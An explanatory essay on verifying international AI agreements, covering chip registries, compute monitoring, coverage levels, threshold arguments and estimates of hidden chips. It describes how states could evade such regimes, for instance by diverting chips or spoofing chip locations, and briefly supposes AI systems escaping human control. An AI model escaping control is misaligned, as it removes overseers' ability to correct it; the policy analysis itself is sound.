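# Does verification of international AI agreements work only at near-complete coverage?

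## What would an AI agreement have to verify?

Verification is how each state in a treaty checks whether the others are keeping their promises. In proposed AI agreements, these promises are mostly limits on how large or capable a system anyone may build, or duties to report such work. A country that holds back while a rival secretly carries on could fall behind in a technology that major powers increasingly treat as a national security priority. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that without verification, states may be unwilling to restrain themselves at all.

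No verification regime would observe everything. Its *coverage* is the share of the relevant things that it can observe. *Assurance* is the confidence that a state can justifiably have in the others' compliance, given those observations. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want warning signs that are reliable and early. Reliable signs give a high *detection probability*, which is the chance that the other parties find a violation of a given size within a given time. Early signs allow *timely detection*, which means that the other parties find the violation while they can still cancel the violator's advantage. How much coverage this takes is disputed.

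### Why most proposals watch chips

Developers *train* a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Running the finished model to answer users is *inference*. Both use computing power, or *compute*, and training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. They measure hardware stocks in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

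This hardware is hard to make and, in bulk, hard to hide. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board that gives the views of independent scientists and not of the UN, lists five properties that make compute suitable for verification. Frontier AI requires it, large installations are conspicuous, chips can be withheld whereas data and algorithms are easily copied, compute can be measured, and production is concentrated. The amount of compute used in training has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Electricity use also makes the largest data centres easier to detect, since they draw as much power as whole power plants produce and release nearly all of it as heat.

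Code and ideas have none of these properties. A training program fits on a portable drive, and a researcher can explain a better algorithm in a conversation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, recommends tracking chips rather than the data centres that house them. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research argues that many data centres train no AI, and that the chip supply chain has bottlenecks that are easier to secure. Watching only the largest data centres would also give a cheater a reason to spread one training run across many small ones.

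Governments worry about what a model can do, and compute is still a proxy for that. As algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether states obeyed a technical rule and whether the rule dealt with the danger, and verification can establish only the first.

### What each instrument shows

A *chip registry* is a record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Its entries could come from manufacturers' sales records, inspectors' counts, or the chips themselves. A chip can provide its rough location by exchanging signals with several distant servers and measuring the delays. A registry doesn't show what a chip is computing. MIRI also warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key inside a present-day chip and use it to fake the chip's location.

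*Compute monitoring* means checking what known chips are doing. Operators could log their workloads for later audit, and auditors could re-run a sample on hardware that both sides trust. Measuring power use and network traffic is less intrusive and could help detect training, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange data very fast. *Article VII*, a draft treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow limits on the connections between chips so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from prohibited training. None of these methods can check chips that the monitors don't know about.

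On-site inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Wasil and colleagues would also send inspectors to chip factories to establish how many chips they make, and to AI developers to interview staff and audit training records. Inspections are limited to the places that a government lets inspectors enter.

Export-control enforcement catches chips as they move between countries. Customs officials can look for shipments that exceed what a region's known data centres need, and can visit a buyer to confirm that the goods are at the location stated in the licence. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that makes such checks on defence exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. But domestically made chips never cross a border, and customs records reveal little about where an imported chip went next. For that reason, CNAS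 (2026), a Washington think tank, favours location verification to keep chips from reaching unauthorised users.

States can supplement all four with *national technical means*, their own methods of watching another country without its consent, such as satellites and signals interception. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that public information about data centres is often incomplete. Satellite images provide an independent check on it.

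### Declared and undeclared activity

These instruments answer different questions, and Baker and colleagues offer the clearest way to sort them. They call a use of compute *declared* if its owner has reported it, and *undeclared* otherwise. A verifier then has three jobs:

- to check that declared uses are what the owner claims, for example that a model really came from the stated training run and really has the properties reported for it;
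- to check that known data centres are doing no unreported work on the side;
- to check that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could serve for violations.

The middle job is to account for all the chip time at declared sites. Suppose a declared data centre holds 10,000 chips, which gives it 300,000 chip-days over 30 days. If the declared jobs account for 240,000, the owner has to explain the other 60,000. The chips may have stood idle, in which case power meters should show it, or they may have been training something. An honest account of every declared job would not settle which, and a complete account of every known site would not reveal a hidden site.

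Baker and colleagues think that six largely independent layers of checks could eventually do all three jobs, although many of the technologies do not exist yet. They deal with large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months, so a regime could be complete by that standard and still miss many small clusters.

### Four kinds of coverage

A statement that a regime "covers 95%" means little until it specifies 95% of what.

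| Coverage of | What the regime can observe | What can escape even at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The holder and location of each relevant chip | Forbidden work on a registered chip |
| Sites | The data centres where relevant computing takes place | Unreported work inside an inspected building |
| Uses | The work that known chips perform | Any work on chips unknown to the regime |
| States | The countries that have joined and accept checks | A secret project inside a member country |

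Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents and a registry accurately lists 95,000 of them, but the agreement gives nobody the right to examine workloads. Verification would then cover 95% of the chips and 0% of their uses. The government could train a forbidden model on registered chips in listed buildings, and every registry entry would still be correct.

In the same country, coverage of sites can vary widely while coverage of chips stays at 95%. Suppose the 95,000 registered chips are in ten large data centres, all open to inspectors. If the 5,000 missing chips are together in one building, inspectors have access to ten of the eleven sites, or 91%. If they are split into groups of 16, each at a separate site, there are more than 300 hidden sites and coverage of sites drops to about 3%.

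The 5,000 missing chips are this country's *residual compute*, the computing power that stays outside monitoring and could be used for violations. If monitors watched all the other chips, a *covert project* (a secret AI programme run by or inside a member state) would have only these 5,000. It could also draw on the other 95,000 if nobody checked what they were used for.

### Three agreements as examples

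As of October 2026, no international agreement in force caps AI training or obliges states to declare it to one another. Some domestic rules already require AI developers to report on their systems, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board does not regard such reporting as a replacement for outside oversight. Work between governments is at an earlier stage. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The three agreements below are proposals, and a verifier would have to check very different things under each.

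The strictest agreement would be a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would cover runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which the paper puts at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility.

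An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If real training achieves 40% of that, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore carry out a run that legally needs approval, but a banned run would take too long unless someone linked many such clusters.

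The halt requires a lot on all four counts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States might gain around six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-China pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up, so coverage of states has to be wide too. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which counting chips cannot verify. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

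A second proposal would let AI development continue under joint supervision. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but speaks for himself, describes the core of the deal. The United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres ("whitesites") that the other country may audit. The deal is meant to keep each government safe even if it expects the other to cheat as much as it can. Training then continues under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same pace.

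Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described further terms in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods, while those that serve customers would keep their work private. Verification would therefore depend heavily on coverage of uses, because an auditor would have to be sure that a machine reserved for customers is not training a model. The deal would start with two states and later take in every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain.

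Plan A also allows the world's stock of chips to keep growing, and it assumes that a small share will stay hidden. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, points out that as the total grows, verifiers must account for a larger percentage of chips to rule out the same amount of rogue compute. In the example above, 95% coverage left 5,000 chips unseen. If the country had a million chips, verifiers would need 99.5% coverage to leave the same number unseen.

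The mildest of the three is a duty to declare large training runs in advance, with no cap on their size. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which a developer notifies its government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would confirm that the notice exists before granting access. At first, the rule would cover only large runs. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

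The violation here is carrying out a large run without giving notice. A verifier would only need to detect that this had happened, not stop the run or judge whether the model is dangerous. The check through rental companies has two gaps. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside supplier to ask for the paperwork, and one that rents can look for capacity in a country that has not joined. The board itself raises this second gap as a problem for checks that depend on where the hardware is.

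## Why might verification be worth little until it is nearly complete?

A developer that can't train a model in one country may find chips in another, and a government that can't hide a project in a registered data centre may build an unregistered one. If cheaters always move to wherever nobody is monitoring, closing most gaps may achieve little, because one remaining gap is enough for them. On this view, assurance is a *threshold good*, which yields little or no benefit until people have supplied nearly all of it. The idea comes from the economics of public goods, which everyone can use at once and nobody can stop others from using.

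### Walls and vaccines

Economists sort public goods by how separate contributions combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian builds on Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work and uses the example of a wall around a city. If the city's safety depends on the wall's total strength, every builder's work adds something. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, safety depends only on the smallest contribution, and economists call this a *weakest-link* good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the largest contribution.

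In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems in the same way. One capable country could build a system to divert an asteroid for everyone. Slowing climate change depends on countries' combined efforts. Jonathan Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of the book that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their absence to matter. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the virus can survive in whichever country does least.

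Verification looks much like a weakest-link system. A verifier has to check declared work, look for unreported work at known sites and search for hidden sites, and a cheater needs to get past only one of these checks. Varian's model also implies that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people share responsibility for them, because it becomes more likely that one of them will decide the effort isn't worth it. Each new member of an AI agreement leaves one fewer place to hide work outside it, but that member's own checks could be the weak ones.

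"Nearly complete" can mean less than 100%. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett explains that if an infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, a country must vaccinate at least a share 1 − 1/R₀ of its people to eliminate the disease there. Unvaccinated people then meet too few susceptible people to keep the disease going. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the critical share is about 83%. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as large, which puts the critical share above 92%. Unless populations mix freely across borders, eradication requires every country to reach the critical share, and a high global average doesn't make up for one country that falls short.

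Below that share, vaccination still does a lot of good. If a country vaccinates 70% of its people against polio, an infected person there infects about two others instead of six. Barrett calls such partial success *control*, as distinct from elimination. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he describes eradication as a binary good, which countries either supply or don't. So a vaccination campaign has a threshold if it aims at eradication, but yields steady returns if it aims to reduce infections. The threshold argument about AI likewise depends on the aim, and is most plausible where the aim is that nobody builds a certain kind of system.

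### Three curves of assurance

Assurance against a particular violation here means the probability that the regime would detect it. Coverage means the share of chips that the regime monitors, and the monitors can see what those chips are doing.

Assurance rises steadily with coverage if the cheater uses a single group of chips and picks it without regard to monitoring. A regime that observes 60% of chips then has a 60% chance of observing the ones used to cheat.

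Each increase in coverage adds less than the last if the violation needs two groups of chips in unrelated places and finding either group exposes it. At 80% coverage, the chance of missing both is 20% of 20%, or 4%, so the chance of detection is already 96%.

The third curve is a step. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents, a violation needs 5,000 of them, and the cheater uses only unobserved chips. At 80% coverage 20,000 chips are unobserved, and at 90% 10,000 are, so the regime detects nothing at either level. Once coverage passes 95%, fewer than 5,000 unobserved chips remain, and the cheater must either give up or use chips that the monitors can see.

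| Next 10 points of coverage | Steady | Diminishing | Step at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 10% | +10 | +19 | 0 |
| 50% to 60% | +10 | +9 | 0 |
| 80% to 90% | +10 | +3 | 0 |
| 90% to 100% | +10 | +1 | +100 |

Negotiators would make different decisions depending on which of these curves is right. If returns diminish, a modest regime gets most of the benefit, and moving from 80% to 90% coverage may not justify the extra intrusion. That same move is worthless if the benefit comes in a step at 95%, unless the parties intend to continue to 95%.

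If a country has S chips and a violation needs V of them, the value of verification steps up when coverage reaches 1 − V/S. This formula resembles the one for the share of people who must be vaccinated to stop a disease from spreading. Better algorithms reduce V. If they cut it from 5,000 chips to 500 in a country with 100,000, the step moves from 95% to 99.5%.

In practice nobody knows V exactly, which weakens the argument. Suppose the verifier thinks the step is equally likely to be anywhere between 90% and 100%. Raising coverage from 90% to 95% then has a 50% chance of passing the step, so each extra point has some value. This uncertainty could grow over time. MIRI discusses the worry that after a halt to frontier development, monitors would be "flying blind" about what a covert project could achieve. One possible response is to run a closely supervised project with only as many chips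 as a cheater might have and see how far it gets. MIRI's post is ambivalent about this, since the halt exists to prevent that kind of research.

### Four premises behind the step

Verification is worth almost nothing until it is nearly complete only if the cheater can choose the gap instead of ending up in it by chance. *Introducing Plan A* assumes such a cheater, and so calls for a deal that is "trustless, ie impossible to cheat". The assumption is fairly safe for gaps in a chip registry, because a government knows what it left out of its own declarations. It is less safe for intelligence work, because a government doesn't know which of its secrets a rival has already discovered, or which engineer will talk.

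For partial verification to be worth little, one undetected success must also be enough for the cheater. This is plausible for AI because a trained model is a set of files that can be copied, so a cheater that succeeds once may not need to cheat again. But a serious project might need years of experiments, several large training runs and then many chips to use the finished model. Monitors would then have many chances to detect it, and the cheater would have to evade them repeatedly.

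The capacity that monitors miss must also be enough for that success. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, build their whole analysis around this condition. They argue that the regime must control capacity wherever there is enough of it to violate an agreement. They count the search for hidden capacity as successful only when no facility above the agreement's compute threshold remains unknown. As the compute needed for a violation falls, they expect this search to fail before other parts of the regime do, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. They are more optimistic about monitoring known facilities and tracking newly made chips, which don't depend on finding hidden capacity.

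People disagree about how fast the necessary capacity will shrink. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another doubted that this could happen in a small laboratory, and estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Early research cited by MIRI provides some evidence against the second commenter's view, since about two-thirds of the recent innovations it covered had needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But MIRI adds that many innovations still have to be shown to work in large training runs, so a project with few chips could have promising ideas that it could not confirm.

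Finally, the other parties must be unable to undo the cheater's success. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". But a copied model still needs chips to run on, and the other parties could target those. MIRI's proposed halt allows responses ranging from sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure. Whether these would work that late depends on how much the cheater has already gained. Punishment would come too late if a few months' lead gives a state lasting superiority, but late detection still has value if rivals can catch up.

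The strict conclusion that incomplete verification is worth almost nothing holds only if all four premises are true. Sceptics of AI agreements seldom set out all four. They tend to start from the missing chips, fear of a rival or the politics of ratification, and each starting point leads to a different argument.

### Missing chips

The technical version of the argument is that the chips outside the regime are enough for the forbidden project, so it hardly matters how well the regime monitors the rest. This argument needs all four premises, and the premise about missed capacity is the most likely to change over time. Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to stating the argument, but they don't say that a regime with gaps is worthless. That conclusion is a reconstruction that combines their condition with the claims that a single success is enough and that nobody can reverse it.

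*Introducing Plan A* accepts the technical version for a possible future in which academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. It argues that "trustless deals become impossible" at that point, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. For the near future, it estimates that a project using only the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the gap only limits how long the deal can last. Both conclusions follow from the same reasoning, with different estimates of what a cheater needs and how long cheating would take.

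### Mutual fear

In the strategic version of the argument, a deal can fail even if nobody cheats. MIRI paraphrases a common objection to its proposed halt, that China would sign, start a covert project and "you wouldn't be able to catch it". MIRI disagrees, but a government that believed the objection would have a reason to start its own project first.

Suppose that, compared with an open race, a state gains B if both sides hold back and loses L if it holds back while its rival cheats. It should hold back only if the probability p that the rival complies satisfies pB > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(B + L). If L equals B, the state must be more than 50% confident that its rival will comply. If L is 19 times B, it must be more than 95% confident. A government that thinks the loser of an AI race loses everything would need to be almost certain.

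This threshold comes from how much confidence states demand, so it can exist even where extra coverage raises assurance steadily. The strategic version therefore requires weaker assumptions than the technical one. States must believe that a hidden project could win a lasting advantage, but they don't have to be right. Doubt can also spread between parties. A state that would accept 80% confidence in its rival's compliance will still prepare to leave if it thinks the rival demands 95% and has only 90%.

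Similarly, in Varian's weakest-link model, each contributor matches the other's effort, so the two can settle at any common level, including zero. Varian expects them to settle at the highest level that both find worthwhile, since both prefer it. Rival states have a harder problem, because a cheater in an AI agreement can gain an advantage from the other side's restraint, whereas a contributor who does less in Varian's model makes the shared system less reliable for both.

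Baker and colleagues report that this fear already affects domestic policy. In the US Congress, technology lobbyists appear to have turned back a push for regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. The Chinese government also retreated from stricter proposals, during a debate in which some people argued that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. This is only indirect evidence about treaties. Lobbyists have commercial reasons to make the argument, and domestic regulation offers no assurance about a foreign rival.

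The strategic version also assumes that governments see a successful secret project as a victory for whoever runs it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan asked how a deal could remain stable once both governments could run superintelligent systems in secret. The commenter tentatively answered that each might refuse to, for fear of losing control of them. That would remove much of the incentive to cheat, but as the commenter noted, governments would have to be far more convinced of the danger than they need to be to sign a deal they can verify.

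### The demand for proof

In the political version of the argument, the legislators and officials who must approve an agreement may reject it if it leaves any room for doubt, however small. Daley's example is the debates over a complete ban on nuclear tests. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. The technique was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to the evader and insist that "any residual possibility was disqualifying". Supporters could reply that evasion was difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences.

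Daley describes this standard without defending it. He expects the same dispute over limits on AI training, where some objections would reveal real defects and others would be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". He is reasoning by analogy, since no legislature has yet voted on a treaty that sets such limits.

Of the three versions, this one assumes the least about AI. None of the four premises has to be true, as long as supporters of the agreement can't disprove them. The threshold is also different. In the technical version, a regime could reach the threshold at 95% coverage and leave the remaining 5% alone. In this version, an opponent who demands proof that nobody is cheating won't be satisfied even at 99.9%, because failing to find violations doesn't prove there are none.

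### Could partial checking be worse than none?

A more radical objection holds that an incomplete regime does harm. It combines two separate worries.

One reason is that incomplete verification might create false confidence. This argument is assembled from points that several authors make for other purposes. Koopmanschap and Barten note that most existing capacity would enter a regime through the declarations that states make when they join, so the regime would at first rely largely on what owners had chosen to report. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that coarse totals, such as the amount of compute used to train a model, reveal little about compliance with more detailed rules. A government could therefore receive accurate figures and clean inspection reports for years and learn almost nothing about a covert project.

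Suppose a government initially sees a 30% chance that its rival has such a project, and the regime finds nothing. If the government assumes that the regime would detect a project 80% of the time, it should lower its estimate to about 8%. But if the project is entirely inside the gap, the regime had no chance of detecting it, and the estimate should have stayed at 30%. The government could then relax its intelligence work or slow its own defensive preparations because of a finding that provided no evidence about the project.

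The government's error here is misreading the report. A government that understood the regime's limits would keep its estimate at 30% and be no worse informed than before. So the objection assumes that leaders will treat a lack of findings as evidence of compliance. That is easy to imagine, particularly if they negotiated the agreement and want it to succeed. This risk is a reason to publish honest estimates of what a regime can miss, but perhaps only a weak reason to have no regime.

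The other worry is that partial verification restrains only those who comply honestly. Baker and colleagues note that, for some dangers, a state that follows the rules while others don't may fall behind its rivals and hardly make anyone safer. Their example is an AI system that, if developed insecurely, would escape human control or help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, causing global damage whichever country had built it. Restraint by some could also make cheating more attractive to others. A reader of MIRI's post suggested that if everyone else stopped, drug cartels might be tempted to build superintelligence with chips that no longer had a legal use. A member of MIRI's team replied that chips would still have a legal, monitored market, and that few people have the necessary skills.

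This worry is strongest where a single reckless project could cause the harm. Where the danger grows with the number of projects or how fast they race, each project that stops reduces it somewhat, even if a cheater continues.

### What the argument turns on

Much of this disagreement is about matters of fact:

- What share of the world's AI chips could monitors find, and how many would they miss?
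- What could a secret project do with the missed chips, how long would it take, and how quickly is the amount it needs falling?
- Can a cheater tell where the gaps are when several different checks overlap?
- How likely must detection be before a government decides that cheating isn't worth the risk?
- Once the others have detected a violation, how long do they have before they can no longer cancel the advantage?
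- How much doubt have governments accepted in earlier agreements, when they also believed that their security was at stake?

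## How much of the world's AI hardware could be accounted for?

To build a chip registry, states would have to find the chips that already exist and then add every new one as it leaves the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the work in roughly this way, with inspectors locating the chips at one point in time and then making sure that none disappears. New chips are easier to register because a few companies make them all, in plants that inspectors could watch. Existing chips are harder because they are scattered around the world and some of their owners obtained them illegally.

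Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centres, but they would rely more on tracking chips, which they expect to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Their reasons are that the chip supply chain is narrow, training could be dispersed, a covert data centre may be hard to detect, and chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate. Chip production records also provide a total, so missing chips leave a shortfall that somebody has to explain, whereas searchers who have found 40 data centres can't tell whether there are 41 or 400.

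### Counting new chips

Nvidia designs most AI chips. A fabrication plant, or *fab*, then uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Each finished processor is combined with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle, and is then installed in a server.

MIRI points to choke points in AI chip production. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC needs for its most advanced chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory.

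| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | EUV machines delivered, where they are and whether they are running |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Intel, SMIC | Wafers processed, working chips and rejects |
| Memory | Two or three makers | Stacks delivered to each customer |
| Design and sale | Nvidia, Huawei and a few others | Serial numbers, orders and deliveries |

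MIRI suggests that inspectors install cameras in the plants and make spot checks. They would count components at different stages of production and compare the numbers. They would also confirm that each plant disposes of defective parts properly, because a plant could report working chips as rejects and sell them secretly.

Suppose a fab finishes 1,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, or 60,000 chips. It reports 42,000 working chips and 18,000 rejects, but inspectors find only 15,000 rejects in the scrap. The other 3,000 may be working chips that somebody has diverted, and they need memory to be useful. If each chip takes six memory stacks, the reported output requires 252,000 stacks and the diverted chips require another 18,000, which should appear in the memory makers' accounts. The cheater would therefore have to falsify the records of at least two companies, probably in different countries.

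Real accounts would be less tidy because the share of working chips varies from batch to batch, memory breaks during assembly, and unsold stock sits in warehouses. If the industry made ten million AI chips a year, an unexplained loss of 0.5% would be 50,000 chips. MIRI expects inspectors to find "effectively all" new chips once monitoring is in place. That seems reasonable for whole shipments, but small, steady losses would be harder to tell from ordinary waste.

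A chip shortage makes secret orders harder to hide. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that TSMC and the main memory suppliers have more orders in 2026 than they can fill, and that some customers are offering double the regular price. In these conditions, a secret order would take capacity from another customer, who would have reason to ask where the chips went. Secret orders would be easier to hide if an agreement reduced demand and left factories with spare capacity.

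A reader of the AI Futures Project's plan proposed a more drastic way to deal with new chips, which was to destroy the fabs, the EUV machines and much of the existing stock of chips. Monitors would then only have to make sure that nobody rebuilt the factories, which the reader thought would take 10 to 20 years. The project replied that this might be as good as its own plan, but that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter more if everyone else had very few.

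### China's own production

Most of these choke points are in the United States or in countries friendly to it. China has a separate supply chain, in which Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them. SMIC has made advanced chips with older lithography equipment instead of EUV machines, so a count of ASML's EUV machines wouldn't show how many chips it can make. Nvidia's sales records also wouldn't show how many chips Huawei sells.

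According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The calculation makes generous assumptions about Huawei, including that it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. The article uses these figures to argue for keeping export controls on China, but the generous assumptions make them closer to a ceiling than to a best guess.

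If Chinese output stayed at about 2% of Nvidia's and nobody inspected it, about 2% of the world's new chips would go unmonitored. That matters to a registry that aims to find nearly every chip. *Introducing Plan A* puts the hidden share of existing chips at only 1.5%. Such a registry therefore needs inspectors inside SMIC's plants, and the plan would give both American and Chinese auditors access to every factory. Without that access, foreign governments would have to estimate SMIC's output from its purchases of equipment and memory.

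### Finding the chips that already exist

A count could start with sales records, because manufacturers know how many chips they have sold and to whom. Scott Alexander expects customer records to lead to most of the chips that aren't in giant data centres. But sales records list only the first buyer, and chips can change hands several times. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power through 2025. Sales records would list those chips under the wrong owner or in the wrong country.

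The world total is easier to establish than any one country's share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that estimates of China's stock vary widely, and recommends that Washington require cloud companies to identify their customers so that officials can learn who uses rented chips. Rentals also complicate a registry. If a Chinese company rents chips that an American company owns and keeps in a third country, it may be unclear which country's total should include them.

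The next step is to ask owners what they have. Suppose manufacturers' records show that 100,000 chips went to buyers in one country. Owners there declare 90,000 and provide papers for another 4,000 that broke or went to buyers abroad. Inspectors could ask to see the broken chips and ask the importing countries to confirm the resales. That leaves 6,000 to explain. Most such gaps would probably come from poor bookkeeping. Resolving those would leave a shorter list of suspicious cases, although a government that planned ahead could have bought its hidden chips through companies with no visible link to it.

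Electricity use provides a check on the declarations. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them need roughly 14 megawatts. If a site declares 10,000 H100s but draws 25 megawatts, its operator would need to explain the difference. The method detects only chips that are running, so it would miss a warehouse of unplugged ones. It also becomes less exact as chips improve, because newer models can do the same work with less power.

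Satellite images can reveal large undeclared sites. They show new buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and repeated images show when construction stopped or resumed. They can't show how many chips are inside, and they are little help with small clusters.

Finally, inspectors can visit sites and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart would also have them install cameras, mainly to check that declared chips aren't moved. This could begin immediately, whereas chips that report their own location probably need better protection against tampering first. A physical count is the most reliable of these methods, but it only covers places that inspectors know about and may enter, so they have to use the cheaper methods to work out where else to look.

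### How many would be missed?

MIRI expects this work to locate the vast majority of existing chips. In the same post, one of its researchers guesses that the work would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but adds that "Nobody knows". The missed chips would include some that owners hid before the agreement began. Others could be gaming chips bought in bulk and modified for AI, although the researcher thinks monitors would easily notice this.

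The upper figure is 50 times the lower one. The post doesn't give a world total for comparison, but other estimates allow a rough one. Epoch AI's median implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so China has at most 25%, and the world total is at least eight million. If the total is eight million, the missed chips would be between about 0.1% and 6% of it, which means coverage of about 94% to 99.9%. Since eight million is a minimum, the true coverage would be somewhat higher at both ends.

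MIRI also expects the hidden stock to shrink as monitors keep searching and chips wear out. The MIRI researcher knows of no good estimates of how fast chips fail, while a commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan had the impression that most break after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed every year, 500,000 would fall to about 164,000 in five years. Chips in storage would last longer, but they can't be used for computing while they are there.

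The figures for Plan A look more precise, but they cover different sets of chips. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of all existing chips. He later writes that Washington could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit.

The plan's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal, and assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It estimates with 80% confidence that such an effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario itself assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with about 200 million at the start of 2029. A median estimate of the project's stock is 1.5 million, before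 allowing for the chance that someone detects the diversion.

All of these can be expressed as shares of the same 200 million:

| Figure | Share of world total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the supplement's range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Secret project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the supplement's range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
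| Alexander's 1.5%, if it refers to the world | 1.5% | 3 million |

Alexander's 1.5% is therefore probably the pessimistic end of the range, rounded up. It could instead be a share of China's stock alone, in which case 500,000 hidden chips would imply that China had about 33 million, or a sixth of the world total. That is possible, but the first reading fits better because the supplement's range is explicitly a share of world computing power.

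A worldwide average can overstate how much of China's hardware the United States has accounted for. Suppose China had 40 million of the 200 million chips, or 20%, and hid 2.8 million, or 1.4% of the world total. The two countries together would have located 98.6% of the world's chips, but American auditors would have found only 93% of China's. A state that wants assurance about one rival needs to know what share of that rival's chips it has found.

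The same number of missed chips can also mean very different coverage as the total stock grows. MIRI's upper guess and the size of the scenario's secret project are both 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is up to 6% of the stock at the end of 2025, but only 0.25% of the scenario's projected stock in 2029.

None of these estimates comes from an attempt to find every chip in a country. MIRI presents its range as a guess. Plan A's estimate comes from a model with stated assumptions, which makes it easier to criticise. Its team members had different intuitions about covert projects, though, and remain quite uncertain. The result also depends heavily on how much warning a cheater gets. A government that starts diverting chips three years before a deal could probably hide more than one that starts a year before, and public negotiations would give governments warning. Scher and Thiergart therefore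 list tracking existing chips among the preparations states should begin early.

### Clusters too small to register

A registry has to exempt small owners, or inspectors would spend their time on university departments and small businesses. In their proposed halt, Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents in one place. A registry could also reduce the work by covering only certain types of chip, as American export controls already do. However, a cheater could use any exemption to keep chips unregistered.

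Scher and Thiergart see this as a serious difficulty. Several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could together do a large training run, and a state that wanted to break an agreement would have a reason to divide its chips this way. They conclude that monitors may have to watch even relatively small data centres. If so, a registration threshold would not be enough on its own.

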